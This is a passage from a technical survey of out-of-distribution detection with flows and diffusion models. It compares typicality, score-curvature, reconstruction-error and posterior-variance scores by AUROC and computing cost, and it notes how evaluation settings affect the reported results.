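For this distribution, T contains the same information as the surprisal, so it also fails to detect the point with one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros elsewhere. The two measurements differ when the data vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose half of the 3,072 coordinates have standard deviation 1 and the other half 0.1. T then depends almost entirely on the coordinates with standard deviation 0.1. If an OOD source doubles the standard deviation of the other half, T rises by only 0.03, less than one standard deviation, while the surprisal rises by 2,304 nats, or 59 standard deviations. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 before calculating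 T makes the two halves more alike. T then rises by 0.50 for the same OOD source, about 19 standard deviations, so the noise level can determine whether the test works.

*SCOPED* chooses the noise levels using only ordinary data. For images, it uses one level with almost no noise and one at which about 95% of the signal remains. T need not be near 1 for real data, so *SCOPED* uses a kernel density estimate to find which values are common among ordinary images at each level. An image's score is determined by the less common of its two values. *SCOPED* uses the same diffusion model, trained on CelebA, for every pair of image sets, so only the kernel density estimate depends on the ordinary data.

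With the Skilling–Hutchinson estimator for the second derivatives, evaluating both noise levels takes about four network passes per image, compared with 1,000 for the diffusion model's likelihood in the same comparison. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.892 over nine pairs, against 0.652 for the likelihood. MSMA, an earlier method, averaged 0.928 with ten passes. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, *SCOPED* reports an AUROC of 0.477, slightly below chance.

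The ratio also perfectly separated the recorded movements of a simulated humanoid trained to stand from those of one trained to walk. But training the diffusion model on more varied recordings often made detection worse, because noisy recordings from partly trained robots overlapped with the others.

### Testing the noise

Bomatter and colleagues test whether the coordinates of z look like independent normal draws. Their test relies on a flow preserving probability. If a set of images has probability 0.001 under the model, the corresponding set of noise arrays also has probability 0.001 under the normal distribution. The test does not use the log determinant, which gives SVHN most of its advantage in density.

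But a set of noise arrays can be improbable even if each array looks normal. For example, a source that always produced the same image would pass the test if that image mapped to an ordinary-looking array. The test can detect only departures that affect its two statistics. These complement each other because the distribution of the coordinates responds more to changes in brightness and the power spectrum responds more to motion blur. Taking the larger of the two quantiles gave an AUROC of 0.946 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.915 when kernel density estimates combined the same statistics.

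Once the flow has computed z, the remaining steps are a sort and a Fourier transform, which take negligible time. The test avoids the divergence calculation that a likelihood requires.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* defines the outlier score as the distance between an image and its reconstruction from z. An exactly invertible flow would recover the original image, but rounding errors grow where the flow changes abruptly, which should happen near the edges of the ordinary data. Before inverting, the method also shifts z by an amount that increases with its distance from the shell, which enlarges the error for atypical inputs. The average AUROC was above 0.95 on full-size ImageNet photographs.

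### Reconstruction error and posterior variance

Diffusion models remove noise, so another possible outlier score is how badly they restore a noisy input. This score can fail for much the same reason as density. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove in *DUO* that the average difference in squared error between OOD and ordinary data is the sum of two terms. The first measures how much harder the OOD data are to denoise, even for a perfect denoiser trained on them, and it can be negative. The second measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. These terms parallel the entropy and the divergence in the formula for surprisal.

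A noisy input also leaves some uncertainty about the clean original, which the posterior variance measures. For an image, this becomes a covariance matrix, and its largest eigenvalues belong to the directions of greatest uncertainty. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use the sum of the largest eigenvalues at several noise levels as an outlier score. They obtain the matrix from the denoiser D through the identity

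Cov(x | x_t) = σ² ∇D(x_t),

where x_t is the noisy input and σ the standard deviation of the noise.

The earlier distribution with peaks at −4 and 4 shows how the two scores differ. The table compares an outlier at 0 with an ordinary input at 4, using the perfect denoiser and averaging over the noise.

| Noise standard deviation | Squared error, input at 0 | Squared error, input at 4 | Posterior variance, input at 0 | Posterior variance, input at 4 |
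|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.5 |

With moderate noise, both scores identify the outlier. Heavy noise hides which peak an input came from, so the denoiser's output tends to lie between the two peaks, close to the outlier. The squared error then ranks the inputs in the wrong order. The posterior variance still ranks them correctly, but the difference between their scores is tiny. Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two parallel sheets of ordinary data with outliers halfway between them.

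The posterior variance cannot detect any outlier if the ordinary data follow a single normal distribution with variance v, because it then equals vσ²/(v + σ²) for every input. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that OOD inputs generally inflate the covariance, and their experiments support this for most pairs of image datasets. One exception was CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where the AUROC was 0.448 with one fixed group of settings.

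Javid and colleagues combine the reconstruction error with a measure of the network's internal sensitivity. They change the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, record how the features in one intermediate layer respond, and add up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses. They rescale both measurements using ordinary data, and the final score is their weighted average. They choose the layer whose sensitivity best separates ordinary images from rotated and flipped copies.

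All these scores describe an entire image, so a small tumour may hardly change them. *LACToS* (Hong, Kheirandish and colleagues, 2026) instead applies typicality to superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A diffusion model generates several plausible versions of the image from noisy copies. The method then compares the surprisal of each group's actual features with the entropy of the features in the generated versions. The calculation treats the pixels in a group as independent draws from one distribution, which is only approximately true. The researchers report more consistent results than earlier methods on tumours in CT scans, unusual features on faces and dangerous objects in X-rayed luggage.

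### Comparing accuracy and computing cost

Javid and colleagues compared many of these methods on 12 pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The table gives some of their AUROCs, and its last column gives the number of network passes per image. The number of passes for the score-curvature ratio comes from *SCOPED*.

| Method | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Average of 12 pairs | Passes |
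|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 0.714 | 0.469 | 0.558 | 0.701 | – |
| Density of states | 0.752 | 0.456 | 0.504 | 0.693 | – |
| Score-curvature ratio | 0.658 | 0.850 | 0.553 | 0.756 | About 4 |
| Posterior eigenvalues | 0.810 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.838 | 7,000 |
| Reconstruction error and sensitivity | 0.986 | 0.872 | 0.876 | 0.897 | 197 |

Their own method had the highest average and took 0.28 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 9.48 seconds for the posterior eigenvalues. On faces at 256 by 256 pixels, its average AUROC against animal faces and microscope images was 0.999. For CIFAR-100 against CelebA, its AUROC was 0.544, little better than chance.

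The same method can score very differently in different papers. The score-curvature ratio averages 0.756 over the 12 pairs in this comparison but 0.892 over the nine pairs in *SCOPED*. The three added pairs, which use CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, are harder, but they account for only about a third of the difference, since the average here on the nine shared pairs is 0.803. The rest must come from the models, image preparation or settings. Results are therefore comparable only within one study. For example, Bomatter and colleagues' 0.946 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN does not show that their test is worse than one that scores 0.986 in another paper.

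The results also depend on how the settings are chosen. Shoushtari and colleagues report an average of 0.869 for the posterior eigenvalues when they used a validation set to choose the noise levels and the way of averaging, and 0.834 when they used the same settings for every pair. *SCOPED* reports 0.944 for a version that uses the best noise level for each pair, which no user could know in advance. It also notes that the settings for DiffPath, a method based on an image's path towards noise, were chosen on the OOD test sets.

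| Method | Data used to choose settings | Network trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio with mutated data | Other OOD sets, or simulated ones | None |
| Compressed file size | None | None, but needs a suitable compressor |
| Density of states | Ordinary data | None |
| Typicality with Rao's test | Ordinary data | None |
| Score-curvature ratio | Ordinary data | Diffusion model trained on CelebA |
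| Noise-space test | Ordinary data | None |
| Posterior eigenvalues | Validation set | None |
| Reconstruction error and sensitivity | Ordinary data, including rotated and flipped copies | None |
| Superpixel typicality | – | ResNet features |

### The effect of pretrained features

Using features from a network trained on a large outside collection can matter more than the choice of test. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, applied the score-curvature ratio to features from networks such as DINOv3, an image model, and Qwen3, a language model, without retraining the networks or using class labels. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.943 with the large version of DINOv3. Javid and colleagues' method, which does not use such features, scored 0.657 on the same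 pair. The comparison is not quite fair, because an encoder trained on a huge image collection was probably trained on many pictures like the out-of-distribution ones.

Barkley and colleagues compared the ratio with the Mahalanobis distance,

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is now the feature array of an input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the ordinary features. This is twice the surprisal under a fitted normal distribution, apart from a constant, so a threshold on it is exactly an HDR test. With smaller or older networks, the better method depended on the dataset. With features from BERT, an early language model, the ratio did better on one text benchmark and the Mahalanobis distance on another. As the networks grew, both methods improved and the gap between them almost disappeared. The one-sided density test that fails on pixels can thus match a more elaborate detector when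 the features are good enough.

The ratio requires a small diffusion model with about 8 million parameters, which takes two minutes to train on one graphics processor. Scoring adds about 5.4 milliseconds per input for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level using SVHN against CelebA and kept it for all other tasks, so the result on that pair is not an independent test.
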